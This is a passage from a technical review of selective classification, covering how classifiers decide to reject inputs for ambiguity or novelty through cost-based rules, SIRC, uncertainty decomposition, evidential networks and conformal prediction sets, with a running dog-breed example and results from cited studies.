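Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived a rule of the same form and describe it as a confidence threshold that changes from input to input. With calibrated confidence, the system labels an input only if

confidence ≥ 1 − c + k × q / (1 − q)

The dog between two breeds needs a confidence of 0.71 but has 0.6. The probable Labrador needs 0.81 but has 0.8. The possible malamute would need 1.37, which is impossible because confidence cannot exceed 1.

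A fixed confidence threshold doesn't account for the chance that an input belongs to a new class, and Narasimhan and colleagues show that its decisions can be arbitrarily bad. If all four known breeds are equally plausible for a photograph, the confidence is 0.25 whether the chance of a new breed is 1% or 90%.

### When the larger term gives the reason

A system that computes both terms could give "ambiguity" as the reason for a rejection if r is larger and "novelty" if the outlier term is larger. This works for the first two dogs. For the third dog, the reason would be "ambiguity", because r is 0.2 and the outlier term is only 0.11, yet the system would have assigned this dog a class if the outlier term had been zero.

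A more careful method checks whether each term exceeds c alone. If only r does, the reason is ambiguity, and if only the outlier term does, the reason is novelty. For a dog with r = 0.4 and q = 0.4, both terms exceed c, so the system should report both reasons. For the third dog, it should report that two moderate risks together exceeded c.

Even a careful reason label describes a weighted risk and doesn't identify the input. "Novelty" means only that the weighted risk of an outlier was too high to accept. The possible malamute has a 60% chance of belonging to a known breed, and the label "husky" would be right 57% of the time. With k = 10, a dog with r = 0.4 and q = 0.05 would have an outlier term of 0.53. That would be the larger term, so the reason would be "novelty" even though the dog almost certainly belongs to a known breed.

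The comparison also requires a common scale with a meaningful zero. Most outlier scores used in practice are distances or energies, not probabilities. Adding 0.1 to every outlier term and to the threshold leaves all decisions unchanged, but the third dog's outlier term becomes 0.21, which exceeds its confidence term of 0.2, so its reason label switches from "ambiguity" to "novelty". A developer who chooses the scale only to reduce errors has no reason to notice the switch, because the errors stay the same.

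The two estimates can also be wrong together. A picture of a cat can make r look high too, so the label "ambiguity" requires evidence that q is low, not just an r that exceeds the outlier term. Even then, r doesn't show why the classifier's label is likely to be wrong.

A reason label read from the terms is therefore justified if r and q are calibrated for the inputs being classified and only one term exceeds c, by more than its likely estimation error. The dog between Labrador and retriever meets this condition if an error of 0.1 in r is unlikely. The third dog can't meet it, however precise the estimates are.

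### Estimating q without labelled outliers

Confidence gives an estimate of r, but q is harder to estimate because the training data contain no outliers. One option is to assume a distribution for the outliers, such as the uniform distribution that a density threshold implies. Another is to use an existing outlier score as the density ratio. Narasimhan and colleagues call this the black-box version of their method, and it is close to the best rule only if the score is close to the true ratio.

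Their other version uses unlabelled inputs that the system has received in use, a mixture of known-class inputs and outliers. It works in three steps:

1. Train a second model to tell the unlabelled photographs from the training photographs. Its output gives a ratio ρ for each photograph, which is how common that kind of photograph is in the mixture compared with the training set.
2. Average ρ over photographs that certainly aren't outliers. Where outliers never occur, ρ equals the share m of known-class photographs in the mixture, so the average estimates m.
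3. Compute q = 1 − m / ρ for each new photograph.

The method needs no labelled outliers. Its last step follows from Bayes' rule and holds if new inputs have the same mixture as the unlabelled ones. Suppose 90% of the photographs in the mixture show known breeds. A kind of photograph that is equally common in both sets has ρ = 1, so q is 0.1, as for the probable Labrador. A kind that is 1.5 times as common in the mixture as in the other set has a q of 0.4, as for the possible malamute.

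However, a small error in m can change the decision. If the estimate were 0.95 instead of 0.9, the probable Labrador's q would drop to 0.05 and its total to 0.25, and the system would label it. Step 2 also requires photographs that no outlier resembles, but Narasimhan and colleagues used a random sample of known-class pictures in their experiments. If malamutes look like some of the huskies in such a sample, the estimate of m is too high. If the overlap is complete, the average of ρ is 1 however many malamutes arrive, and the method finds no outliers. Fang and colleagues identified the same obstacle to learning from known-class data.

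The outliers in the mixture also have to resemble later ones. The researchers tested this with a CIFAR-100 classifier on test sets that were half outliers. They counted a missed outlier three times as heavily as a mislabelled known-class picture and averaged the penalty over many rejection rates. When the mixture contained the same kind of outliers as the test, the version trained on it had the lowest penalty on five of seven test sets. When the mixture contained unrelated random pictures, a black-box version did better on four of five. On house numbers, for example, the penalty was 0.204 for the best black-box version, 0.289 for the version trained on the mixture, and 0.318 for plain confidence.

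Training on the wrong outliers can be much worse than that. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, tested a detector that combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of a network, using weights learned from example outliers. When the examples were photographs of scenes, the detector separated scenes from the known-class pictures, taken from CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the examples were house numbers, its AUROC for scenes was 0.03, which means it nearly always ranked a scene as more familiar than a CIFAR-100 picture.

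### SIRC: multiplying instead of adding

A popular practical method, SIRC, avoids estimating q. Xia and Bouganis introduced it in 2022, and it multiplies a confidence score by a factor that depends on an outlier score. If the confidence score is the largest softmax probability, the rule amounts to

reject the input if (1 − confidence) × (1 + e^(−z)) > t

Here z is a rescaled score that is high for familiar inputs, and t is a threshold. For a familiar input, the factor is close to 1, so the decision depends mainly on confidence. For an unfamiliar input, the factor is larger, so the input needs higher confidence to get a label.

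With t = 0.3, a dog with a confidence of 0.95 is rejected only if the factor exceeds 6. At a confidence of 0.999, the factor must exceed 300, and at exactly 1 no factor is large enough. By contrast, a large q is enough for the additive rule to reject an input even if r is 0. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore conclude that SIRC can be sub-optimal.

Their own tests on ImageNet show a possible advantage of SIRC's product. They compared both rules on eight sets of outliers, without using any outliers for training. With a residual as the outlier score, the additive rule had the lowest penalty on five sets but did worse than plain confidence on the other three. On the hardest of these three, ImageNet-O, its penalty was 0.378, against 0.325 for confidence. With a score based on the size of the features, the additive rule did worse than confidence on all eight sets. SIRC with the residual gained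 less on the five easy sets, but its penalty was never more than 0.002 above that of confidence.

The additive rule is optimal with the true q, but a poor estimate of q can make it perform much worse because the estimate can force a rejection by itself. In SIRC, a confident prediction limits the effect of a poor outlier score. A developer who doesn't trust the outlier score may therefore prefer SIRC, even though it has weaker theoretical support.

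A system that uses SIRC can still give a reason for a rejection. If 1 − confidence exceeds t without the outlier-score factor, low confidence was sufficient. Otherwise, the rejection also depended on the outlier score. But the factor is not a probability, so this reason doesn't indicate how likely the input is to be an outlier.

### Detecting errors and detecting outliers

Jaeger and colleagues had already called for testing the detection of misclassifications and outliers together. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that better outlier detection doesn't necessarily improve the detection of misclassifications.

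Tests since then have mostly measured whether a system rejects the right inputs. To test whether it also gives the right reason, a study would have to count how many rejections labelled "novelty" were outliers and how many labelled "ambiguity" lay between known classes. None of the studies below did this.

Franc and colleagues combined confidence with a nearest-neighbour distance. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 pictures as outliers, the distance was better at detecting outliers (AUROC 0.896, against 0.871 for confidence), but confidence was better at avoiding wrong labels. The combination matched the better score at each task, but the practical gain was small. With 80% of the known-class pictures accepted, the error rate among them was 0.68% with confidence, 0.67% with the distance and 0.65% with both.

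The paper's results don't quite support its statement that its combinations beat the other methods on every measure. With handwritten digits as known data and pictures of clothing as outliers, a single score, ReAct, reached an AUROC of 0.985, while the better of the two combinations reached 0.976. Choosing the weight of each score also required labelled outliers, which a developer may not have.

#### Two scores with two thresholds

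Li, Sha and colleagues accept an input only if it passes one threshold for confidence and another for an outlier score. They evaluate this rule with an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of accepted pictures that are correctly labelled, and recall, the share of known-class pictures that are accepted and correctly labelled. Suppose a test has 1,000 known-class pictures and some outliers, and the system accepts 800 pictures, including 600 known-class pictures with correct labels. Precision is then 75%, recall is 60% and the F1 score is 67%.

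They tried a dozen outlier scores alongside confidence, on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. "Near" outliers were pictures of similar subjects, such as those in CIFAR-10, and "far" outliers included handwritten digits and textures. The table shows plain confidence and the best pair for each test. The second measure is the average error rate across all levels of coverage, counting every accepted outlier as an error.

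| Known data and outliers | F1: confidence | F1: best pair | Average error: confidence | Average error: best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 67.4% | 67.7% | 20.3% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 57.0% | 59.2% | 36.8% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, near | 70.6% | 70.7% | 24.1% | 22.6% |
| ImageNet, far | 79.1% | 79.6% | 9.8% | 7.7% |

Adding a second score helped with far outliers but did little for near ones. In a dog breed classifier, it would probably help somewhat with cats and textures but hardly at all with malamutes.

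These gains are also optimistic, because the measures use the best pair of thresholds for the test data. That pair can never do worse than confidence alone, since a developer can always set the second threshold so low that it has no effect. Li, Sha and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test, choosing thresholds on CIFAR-10 outliers and then applying them to handwritten digits. The F1 score was 24.4% with confidence, 24.9% with ReAct and 26.0% with both. With the best possible thresholds for the digits, using both scores would have given 31.9%. Choosing the thresholds on CIFAR-10 outliers therefore lowered F1 by almost six percentage points, more than the one or two points gained by adding a second score.

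On CIFAR-100, training the classifier better helped more than adding a second score. The researchers' training method, SURE+, blends and distorts the training images and averages the network's weights over time. With the confidence score alone, it raised F1 from 67.4% to 70.7% for near outliers and from 57.0% to 61.4% for far ones.

They also tested the additive rule with the two black-box scores that Narasimhan and colleagues had used. On CIFAR-100, one score left the average error unchanged and the other lowered it slightly. On ImageNet, both raised it slightly. The original paper reported much larger gains, but the two studies used different networks and outliers, and the original put three times the weight on missed outliers, which favours any method that rejects more of them.

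The study could have tested whether the system rejects inputs for the right reason, because the system can record which threshold an input failed and every picture was either an outlier or of a known class. But the study's measures count a rejection as a complete success even when an outlier is rejected for low confidence or a mislabelled known-class picture fails the outlier threshold.

#### One score for every problem

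Capelli and colleagues instead use a single score, MACS, meant to detect wrong labels, outliers and deliberate attacks. For each of many layers in a network, MACS estimates which classes the layer's activity points to. It then compares this map of layers and classes with the typical map for the predicted class. The typical map is an average over training examples that the network labelled correctly and with high confidence. If the network labels a dog as a husky but its activity in the early and middle layers doesn't match the typical husky map, the prediction gets a low score.

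MACS was tested on two networks trained on CIFAR-100. BIM and DeepFool are attacks that change a picture slightly so that the network mislabels it. BIM makes the network confident in the wrong label, while DeepFool leaves the wrong label scoring only slightly higher than the next one. The figures are AUROCs.

| Task | VGG16: confidence | VGG16: MACS | ViT-B/16: confidence | ViT-B/16: MACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
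| Detecting wrong labels | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting scenes | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Detecting house numbers | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Detecting BIM attacks | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Detecting DeepFool attacks | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Confidence was better at finding ordinary mistakes, but MACS was far better at finding attacks that raise confidence. Because nobody knows in advance which problem will occur, the researchers set a single threshold that accepts 95% of correctly labelled pictures. Averaged over corrupted pictures, outliers and attacks, the ViT-B/16 system still accepted 53% of the bad inputs with MACS and 60% with confidence.

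MACS decides whether to reject an input but doesn't identify the reason. Its map of layers and classes might differ between wrong labels, outliers and attacks, but MACS reduces the map to one number before making the decision.

#### Does distance help to find mistakes?

An outlier score can also help with known-class inputs, because a classifier is more likely to mislabel an unusual husky than a typical one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, used this to decide which inputs people should check first when testing a network. They compute two scores from the nearest training examples of each class:

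ambiguity = probability of the runner-up class / probability of the predicted class

atypicality = 1 / density of the predicted class at the input

They take logarithms of both scores, rescale them to between 0 and 1, and add them with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. They tested the sum on four image and two text data sets, each in an ordinary, a corrupted and an attacked version. It put the wrong labels nearer the front of the queue than any other method they tested in 14 of 18 tests, and came second in the other four.

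On ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, the rule scored 78.8 and plain confidence scored 77.1, on a scale where a random order gets 50 and the best possible order gets about 90. When attacked pictures were included, the rule scored 55.6 and plain confidence scored 49.6. Ambiguity was the main signal throughout, and for a set of 100 ImageNet classes the best weight for atypicality was only 0.01.

Every test input had a correct label on the list, so the study measured how well the sum finds mistakes and provides little evidence about new classes. It does provide the two named scores that a reason label would need, and a drawing of artificial data in which each score finds mistakes that the other misses. But the scores are unsuitable for this as they stand, because they are rescaled using the lowest and highest values in the test set. Adding one extremely odd picture lowers the atypicality of all the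 others, so a reason label based on the larger term could change even though the input and the classifier had not.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports an experiment in which adding a distance score made a formula worse at predicting a classifier's mistakes. The classifier mislabelled 708 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Confidence separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.923, while the distance to the average of the predicted class had an AUROC of 0.822. A formula fitted to predict mistakes from confidence, entropy (a measure of how widely the probability is spread) and this distance had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.924 for a formula without the distance.

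Most of the harm was among the most trusted predictions. The 5,000 most trusted labels included 8 mistakes when ranked by confidence and 34 when ranked by the formula with all three scores. Gogulapati also looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate below 5% with a statistical guarantee. With 1,000 labelled pictures to set the threshold, the system could label 84.8% of the test pictures using confidence and 80.6% using the three-score formula. With 250 pictures, it could still label 70.8% using confidence, but no threshold for the three-score formula met the guarantee, so a system using that formula would have had to reject everything.

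The experiment covered one training run and used a crude distance that ignores how features vary together. Li, Chen and colleagues instead used the density of nearby examples and gave it a small weight. The experiment also contained no outliers, so the outlier term in the cost-based rule was zero for every picture, and a distance could help only by improving the estimate of r. The result is a reason not to add a distance score by default, but it doesn't show how well the same distance would detect a cat, or whether "novelty" would be the right reason for rejecting one.

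## Splitting uncertainty into noise and missing knowledge

The cost-based rule needs an estimate of how likely an input is to be an outlier, which is hard to get without examples of outliers. Another proposal measures both ambiguity and novelty by splitting the classifier's uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty (noise) would mark ambiguity, and epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge) would mark novelty. For two classes, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes the first as overlap between the classes and the second as a lack of training data near the input.

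*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) reports results that favour the proposal. On data far from the training set, the vision networks' epistemic uncertainty rose considerably and their aleatoric uncertainty did not. A larger training set lowered the epistemic part and left the aleatoric part about the same. If this were true in general, a system could identify the reason for a rejection by checking which part was high.

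### Noise plus disagreement

To measure the two parts, developers need several predictions for the same input. A deep ensemble gets them from several networks that developers train separately. A cheaper method, MC dropout, runs one network many times and switches off a different random set of its units each time. The usual formula then works with entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

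entropy(p) = −[p_1 × log₂ p_1 + ... + p_K × log₂ p_K]

The unit is the bit. With two classes, a certain prediction has an entropy of 0 bits and a 50/50 prediction has 1 bit. For an ensemble, the total splits as follows:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The average entropy estimates the noise, and the disagreement estimates the missing knowledge. Developers compute the disagreement by subtracting the average entropy from the total.

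Suppose an ensemble has two members and two classes, husky and Labrador. The table gives each member's probabilities in that order.

| Input | Member 1 | Member 2 | Total | Noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog between the two breeds | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Dog in an unfamiliar setting | 100/0 | 0/100 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Cat | 98/2 | 98/2 | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits | 0 |

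The average prediction for each dog is 50/50, so a confidence threshold rejects both without distinguishing them. Splitting the uncertainty does distinguish them, because both members predict 50/50 for the first dog, while each predicts a different breed with certainty for the second. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the same two patterns in larger ensembles and calibrates the two parts of the uncertainty separately.

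The ensemble accepts the cat because its average confidence of 0.98 is above the threshold of 0.8. Both members learned from the same pictures, so both may have learned that pointed ears and grey fur mean "husky". Disagreement reveals missing knowledge only if the members generalize differently to inputs that the training pictures don't cover.

The formula also caps total uncertainty at 1 bit when there are two classes, so an input with 0.9 bits of noise can have at most 0.1 bits of disagreement. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, point out that an input with the maximum noise can't have any disagreement. A dog that could be either breed, photographed in a blizzard, should score high on both parts, but the formula doesn't allow it.

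### Networks that output an amount of evidence

An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for training or use. In 2018, Malinin and Gales proposed prior networks, and Sensoy and colleagues proposed evidential learning. Both methods train a single network to output a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is.

In evidential learning, the network outputs an amount of evidence e_k for each class, which works like a count of examples. With K classes and a total evidence of E,

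probability of class k = (e_k + 1) / (E + K)

lack of evidence = K / (E + K)

| Input | Evidence for husky | Evidence for Labrador | Probability of husky | Lack of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear husky | 98 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Dog between the two breeds | 49 | 49 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

Conflicting evidence would then indicate ambiguity, and a lack of evidence would indicate novelty. The cat's row shows the intended output, which training has to produce. Developers of a prior network supply example outliers, as in outlier exposure, and train the network to treat every set of probabilities as equally plausible for those inputs. Evidential learning doesn't need example outliers, because its training rewards evidence for the correct class and penalises evidence for the others.

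But a training photograph comes only with a label such as "husky", which doesn't specify how much evidence the network should output. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens and colleagues (2024) compared evidential methods with a reference distribution that a faithful method should reproduce, and concluded from theory and experiments that the methods don't represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) trained evidential networks on samples of different sizes. Accuracy improved with more data, but the epistemic uncertainty for ordinary test inputs stayed almost constant when it should have shrunk towards zero.

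*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses evidential learning despite this criticism. It accepts a proof that the distribution with the lowest training loss collapses to a single point, which would leave no epistemic uncertainty. But it argues that the result can still be a useful proxy, because an added term spreads probability over explanations that fit the data about equally well, and stopping the training early prevents the collapse. Such a proxy may be enough for ranking inputs, but a score like "lack of evidence: 0.6" has no fixed meaning, so a reason label can't be based on it.

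Even a correct Dirichlet distribution doesn't guarantee that noise and missing knowledge will be separated correctly. With no evidence, every division of probability between husky and Labrador is equally plausible, and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The entropy formula assigns 0.72 bits to noise and 0.28 to disagreement, because most of the possible divisions are themselves uncertain predictions. Since there is no evidence, one would expect the whole bit to count as missing knowledge.

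### Testing whether the parts separate

Later tests cast doubt on Kendall and Gal's finding that aleatoric uncertainty stays steady for inputs far from the training data. Valdenegro-Toro (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that aleatoric estimates were unreliable for outliers and that learning one type of uncertainty affected the other.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) carried out the first large comparison in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They implemented 19 methods and tested 18 of them on ImageNet, starting from the same pretrained network and training each method five times. For the 12 methods to which the entropy formula applies, they computed the rank correlation between the two parts, which is 1 if both put the pictures in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.99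 on ImageNet and was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods on CIFAR-10. A picture with a high noise estimate therefore nearly always had high disagreement too.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because ImageNet has fewer examples of ambiguous kinds of picture. Using a related formula, Mucsányi and colleagues put the unavoidable part at no more than 0.45. They got a much lower correlation, 0.15, by pairing a plain classifier's uncertainty with a separate score, a Mahalanobis distance.

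That pair is less promising than it looks. The Mahalanobis method detected outliers best, but it had been trained on the same image corruptions used in the test, at the same severity. Its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity. The noise estimates weren't accurate. For almost all methods, their rank correlation with disagreement among human annotators was between 0.37 and 0.46. Evidential networks were much better than the other methods at giving wrong labels a high uncertainty, but they also mislabelled more pictures, and their advantage disappeared among versions with similar accuracy.

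#### Changing one cause at a time

De Jong and colleagues object to using correlation as the test. If the breeds that are hardest to tell apart are also the rarest in the training data, good estimates of noise and missing knowledge should rise together. They therefore changed one cause at a time:

- They trained on between 1% and 100% of the data. Less data should raise the disagreement and leave the noise estimate alone.
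- They gave between 0% and 100% of the training examples a random label. This should raise the noise estimate and leave the disagreement alone.

In both experiments, they measured how closely each estimate followed the loss of accuracy. The table shows the absolute value of each correlation for an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet.

| Cause of the lost accuracy | Noise estimate: ideal | Noise estimate: measured | Disagreement: ideal | Disagreement: measured |
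|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 1 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Less training data | 0 | 0.947 | 1 | 0.974 |

The disagreement behaved almost exactly as it should, but the noise estimate tracked the amount of training data nearly as closely as it tracked the random labels. In this system, high disagreement would be a fair sign of missing knowledge, but a high noise estimate would be weak evidence of class overlap.

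De Jong and colleagues summarise the results by averaging the four deviations from the ideal, so lower is better. This ImageNet ensemble scores 0.248. A method that reported its total uncertainty twice would score 0.5 at best, because even if that total tracked both causes perfectly, it would not separate them. On four smaller data sets, four ways of producing the predictions had average scores between 0.363 and 0.460 with the entropy formula. An alternative formula, which estimates noise as a variance in the raw class scores, scored between 0.507 and 0.729.

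The results were worse for networks that started from pretrained weights. Three networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 from the same weights barely disagreed, and their score was 0.545, against 0.332 for training from scratch. This matters for real systems because fine-tuning is common. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a similar problem in large models, where the epistemic part can vanish as the network grows, so the total mostly reflects the noise estimate.

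These are all averages over whole data sets. Explaining a single rejection would require a correct split for that input, and De Jong and colleagues caution that a good average doesn't guarantee one.

#### Results from 2026

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built data for which they could calculate the true uncertainty. They took the inputs of 13 real data sets and generated the answers from known random functions with known noise. The tasks were to predict numbers, so the results may not carry over to classifiers.

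Across 17 methods, the rank correlation with the truth ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for noise and from 0.16 to 0.69 for missing knowledge. Two methods based on Gaussian processes did best on both, and evidential learning was among the worst. True noise and true missing knowledge had an average correlation of 0.42 when missing knowledge meant the spread of functions that still fit the data. An ordinary ensemble's estimates of the two had a correlation of 0.36, so by this measure they weren't too closely correlated. Wizgall and colleagues, who include Mucsányi, conclude that excess correlation between the estimates is a less severe problem than the 2024 benchmark suggested. The excess was larger when they also counted a model's systematic errors as missing knowledge.

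In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) tested 14 methods on pictures labelled by several people, about 50 per test picture for CIFAR-10. They treated the share of people who chose each label as its true probability and defined epistemic uncertainty as regret, the classifier's expected loss minus the lowest possible expected loss for that picture. If 60% of dogs that look like the one in a picture are Labradors, a classifier that answers "Labrador" is wrong 40% of the time but has no regret, because no other answer does better. A classifier that answers "retriever" is wrong 60% of the time, so its regret is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

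The true noise and the regret had a correlation of 0.87 on CIFAR-10, which supports de Jong and colleagues' objection. The correlation also makes this popular data set a poor test of whether a method separates the two. Two other data sets were more informative because total error and regret ranked their pictures differently. On those two data sets, combining a method's two estimates brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the best possible trade-off than using its better estimate alone.

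### The dispute over two parts

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the problem starts with the concepts, because researchers use two words for many different quantities. "Aleatoric" can refer to the spread of the training labels or the test labels, the uncertainty a model would keep after unlimited training, or the average entropy in the formula. These quantities can differ widely. If careless annotators labelled the training photographs and experts labelled the test photographs, the spread is high in the training labels but may be close to zero in the test labels.

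On this view, the terms in the entropy formula are only estimates. In the example without any evidence, later data might reveal that all such animals are huskies, which would leave no noise, or that half of them are, which would leave 1 bit. The 0.72 bits are an average over these possibilities, not a measure of actual class overlap. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested the formula on models simple enough to calculate exactly. With few examples, disagreement was a poor estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, but it improved as the number of examples grew to 1,000. The estimate is therefore least reliable where examples are scarce, which is where novelty rejection would depend on it most.

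One proposal starts from a decision and the losses that could result from it. It defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, and the reducible part as how much a specified way of collecting data would lower that loss. When two breeds look the same in photographs, a DNA test could lower the loss even if more photographs would not, so "reducible" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the data.

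*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves this point with a noise-free case in which no amount of data from the usual source removes the uncertainty, but one observation of another kind does. For example, summer photographs might never show whether a certain breed turns white in winter, but a single winter photograph would. The entropy formula would count this uncertainty as epistemic, but the common definition, which covers only uncertainty that more training data removes, would not.

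Defenders of the split have accepted much of this criticism. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, whose survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) made the distinction widely known in the field, helped write *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. The paper keeps the two parts but ties them to a stated loss, and it too says that researchers must specify which decision an estimate should support. Once the loss is fixed, noise and regret are well defined and add up to the expected error.

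The two parts can then serve a purpose. In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025), Franc and Paplhám describe a system that rejects an input only if its expected regret is too high. It would label the dog that is a Labrador with probability 0.6, because nobody could do better from the same information. Chow's rule would reject that dog at a rejection cost of 0.3. Paplhám and colleagues prove that if a system has to limit both its error rate and its regret, the best rule compares a threshold with

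(1 − λ) × noise + λ × regret

where λ lies between 0.5 and 1. At 0.5 the rule is equivalent to Chow's, and at 1 it ignores noise. Ignoring noise makes sense only if the person who receives the rejections has no additional information.

This reply defends the two parts as quantities but makes them less useful as reasons for a rejection. Regret also includes errors that arise because the model is too simple, and these can occur on ordinary photographs. Wizgall and colleagues therefore split epistemic uncertainty again, into the spread of answers that fit the data and the gap between the model's prediction and the average of those answers. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) also uses three terms: bias, variance and a generalised entropy. A large gap or bias is a reason to improve the model, and it would be wrong to label it "novelty".

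### Outliers and new classes stay together

Even a perfect split would not separate an outlier from a new class, because both parts describe uncertainty about which known label is right. An ensemble's members might disagree over whether a dachshund in snow is a "dachshund" or a "Labrador", and over whether a malamute is a "husky" or a "Labrador". Each photograph could have 1 bit of disagreement, although only the dachshund's correct label is among the known labels.

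The tests above provide no evidence against this. All the outliers in Mucsányi and colleagues' main benchmark were corrupted pictures of known classes. Paplhám and colleagues note that outlier detection tests don't distinguish between new classes, corrupted pictures and changes of domain.

High epistemic uncertainty isn't even a dependable sign that an input is one or the other. Li and colleagues point out that unlimited data on the known classes would eliminate uncertainty about a model's settings, and with it the epistemic uncertainty, but new classes would still exist. They tested this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that kept a range of plausible settings for its last layer. As the training data grew, the range narrowed and the classifier got worse at detecting outliers, approaching the performance of a single network.

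Wizgall and colleagues found a similar gap with wine. They trained their methods on measurements of white wines and used the estimates of missing knowledge to pick out red ones. Red wines are mostly far from white ones, and the two best methods in the main test reached AUROCs of about 0.98. They then compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data. The same two methods dropped to 0.53 and 0.55, and the best method, an ensemble, reached 0.67. A classifier trained on both kinds of wine reached 0.95, so the measurements did contain enough information to tell them apart.

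## Prediction sets: several labels or none

Estimates of noise or disagreement use different scales in different methods. Conformal prediction puts these scores on a common scale by comparing them with labelled examples. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces the approach to Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the 1990s. Conformal prediction outputs a prediction set, which can hold one label, several or none. Several labels suggest ambiguity and an empty set suggests that no known class fits, so the size of the set could indicate why the classifier rejected an input.

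### From scores to a set

For a classifier of huskies and Labradors, the method has four steps:

1. Developers hold out some labelled examples from training, say 99 huskies and 99 Labradors.
2. They choose a nonconformity score, which is high if an input fits a class badly, such as the distance to the average husky. They compute it for each held-out dog and its own breed.
3. For a new dog, the system computes one score per breed and turns each into a p-value:

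   p-value for class k = (1 + held-out examples of class k that fit at least as badly) / (1 + all held-out examples of class k)

4. The set contains every label whose p-value exceeds a chosen error level, α.

If 41 of the 99 held-out huskies fit "husky" at least as badly as the new dog does, its p-value for husky is 42/100, or 0.42. With α = 0.1, three dogs might get these sets:

| p-value for husky | p-value for Labrador | Set | Apparent reason |
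|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.31 | Husky, Labrador | Ambiguity |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | Husky | (accepted) |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | Empty | Nothing known fits |

The p-value of 0.04 means that only about 4% of Labradors fit the breed as badly as this dog does. It isn't the probability that the label is right. The p-values don't have to add up to 1, so unlike softmax probabilities, they can all be low.

The apparent reason for a rejection depends on α. The third dog gets both labels at α = 0.01, only "husky" at 0.025 and no label at 0.1. The first dog's set is also empty at 0.45. Credibility and conformal confidence don't depend on α. Credibility is the largest p-value, and conformal confidence is 1 minus the second largest. The first dog has a credibility of 0.42 and a conformal confidence of 0.69. The third has 0.03 and 0.98, so "husky" fits badly and "Labrador" fits even worse.

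### What the guarantee covers

If new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. Because the p-values above compare a dog only with held-out dogs of one breed, the guarantee holds for each breed separately. Within each breed, it is still an average over many dogs. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, note that no method can guarantee the same coverage for every input without stronger assumptions or infinite data.

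An empty set never contains the true label, so it counts as an error whenever the input belongs to a known class. At α = 0.1, up to 10% of ordinary huskies and Labradors can therefore get an empty set. If malamutes are rare, most dogs with empty sets may be of known breeds, as with other rejectors.

With two classes, a set with both labels is always right, so the remaining errors all fall on the single labels. *Classification with Reject Option* accepts only single labels, treats two labels as ambiguity rejection and an empty set as novelty rejection, and proves that

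error rate of single labels = (α − share of empty sets) / share of single labels

Suppose a system classifies 1,000 dogs with an α of 0.1, so about 100 sets miss the true label. If 40 sets are empty and 600 have one label, the other 60 errors fall on those 600 dogs, a rate of 10%. If no sets are empty and only 400 have one label, all 100 errors fall on those 400 dogs, a rate of 25%. An α of 0.1 therefore doesn't limit errors among accepted inputs to 10%, but the system can estimate that error rate by counting its empty and single-label sets, without knowing the new dogs' breeds.

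The formula is exact if the system learns each true label before making its next prediction and breaks ties at random. The paper derives a correction for a fixed held-out set, which earlier work had left out. In a test on 1,055 chemicals, at most about 40% of the sets had a single label at any α, so the system rejected at least about 60% of the inputs. On a set of emails, very low error rates were possible, but perhaps only with too many rejections. Every input in these tests belonged to one of two known classes, so the results support the error formula but don't support treating an empty set as a sign of novelty.

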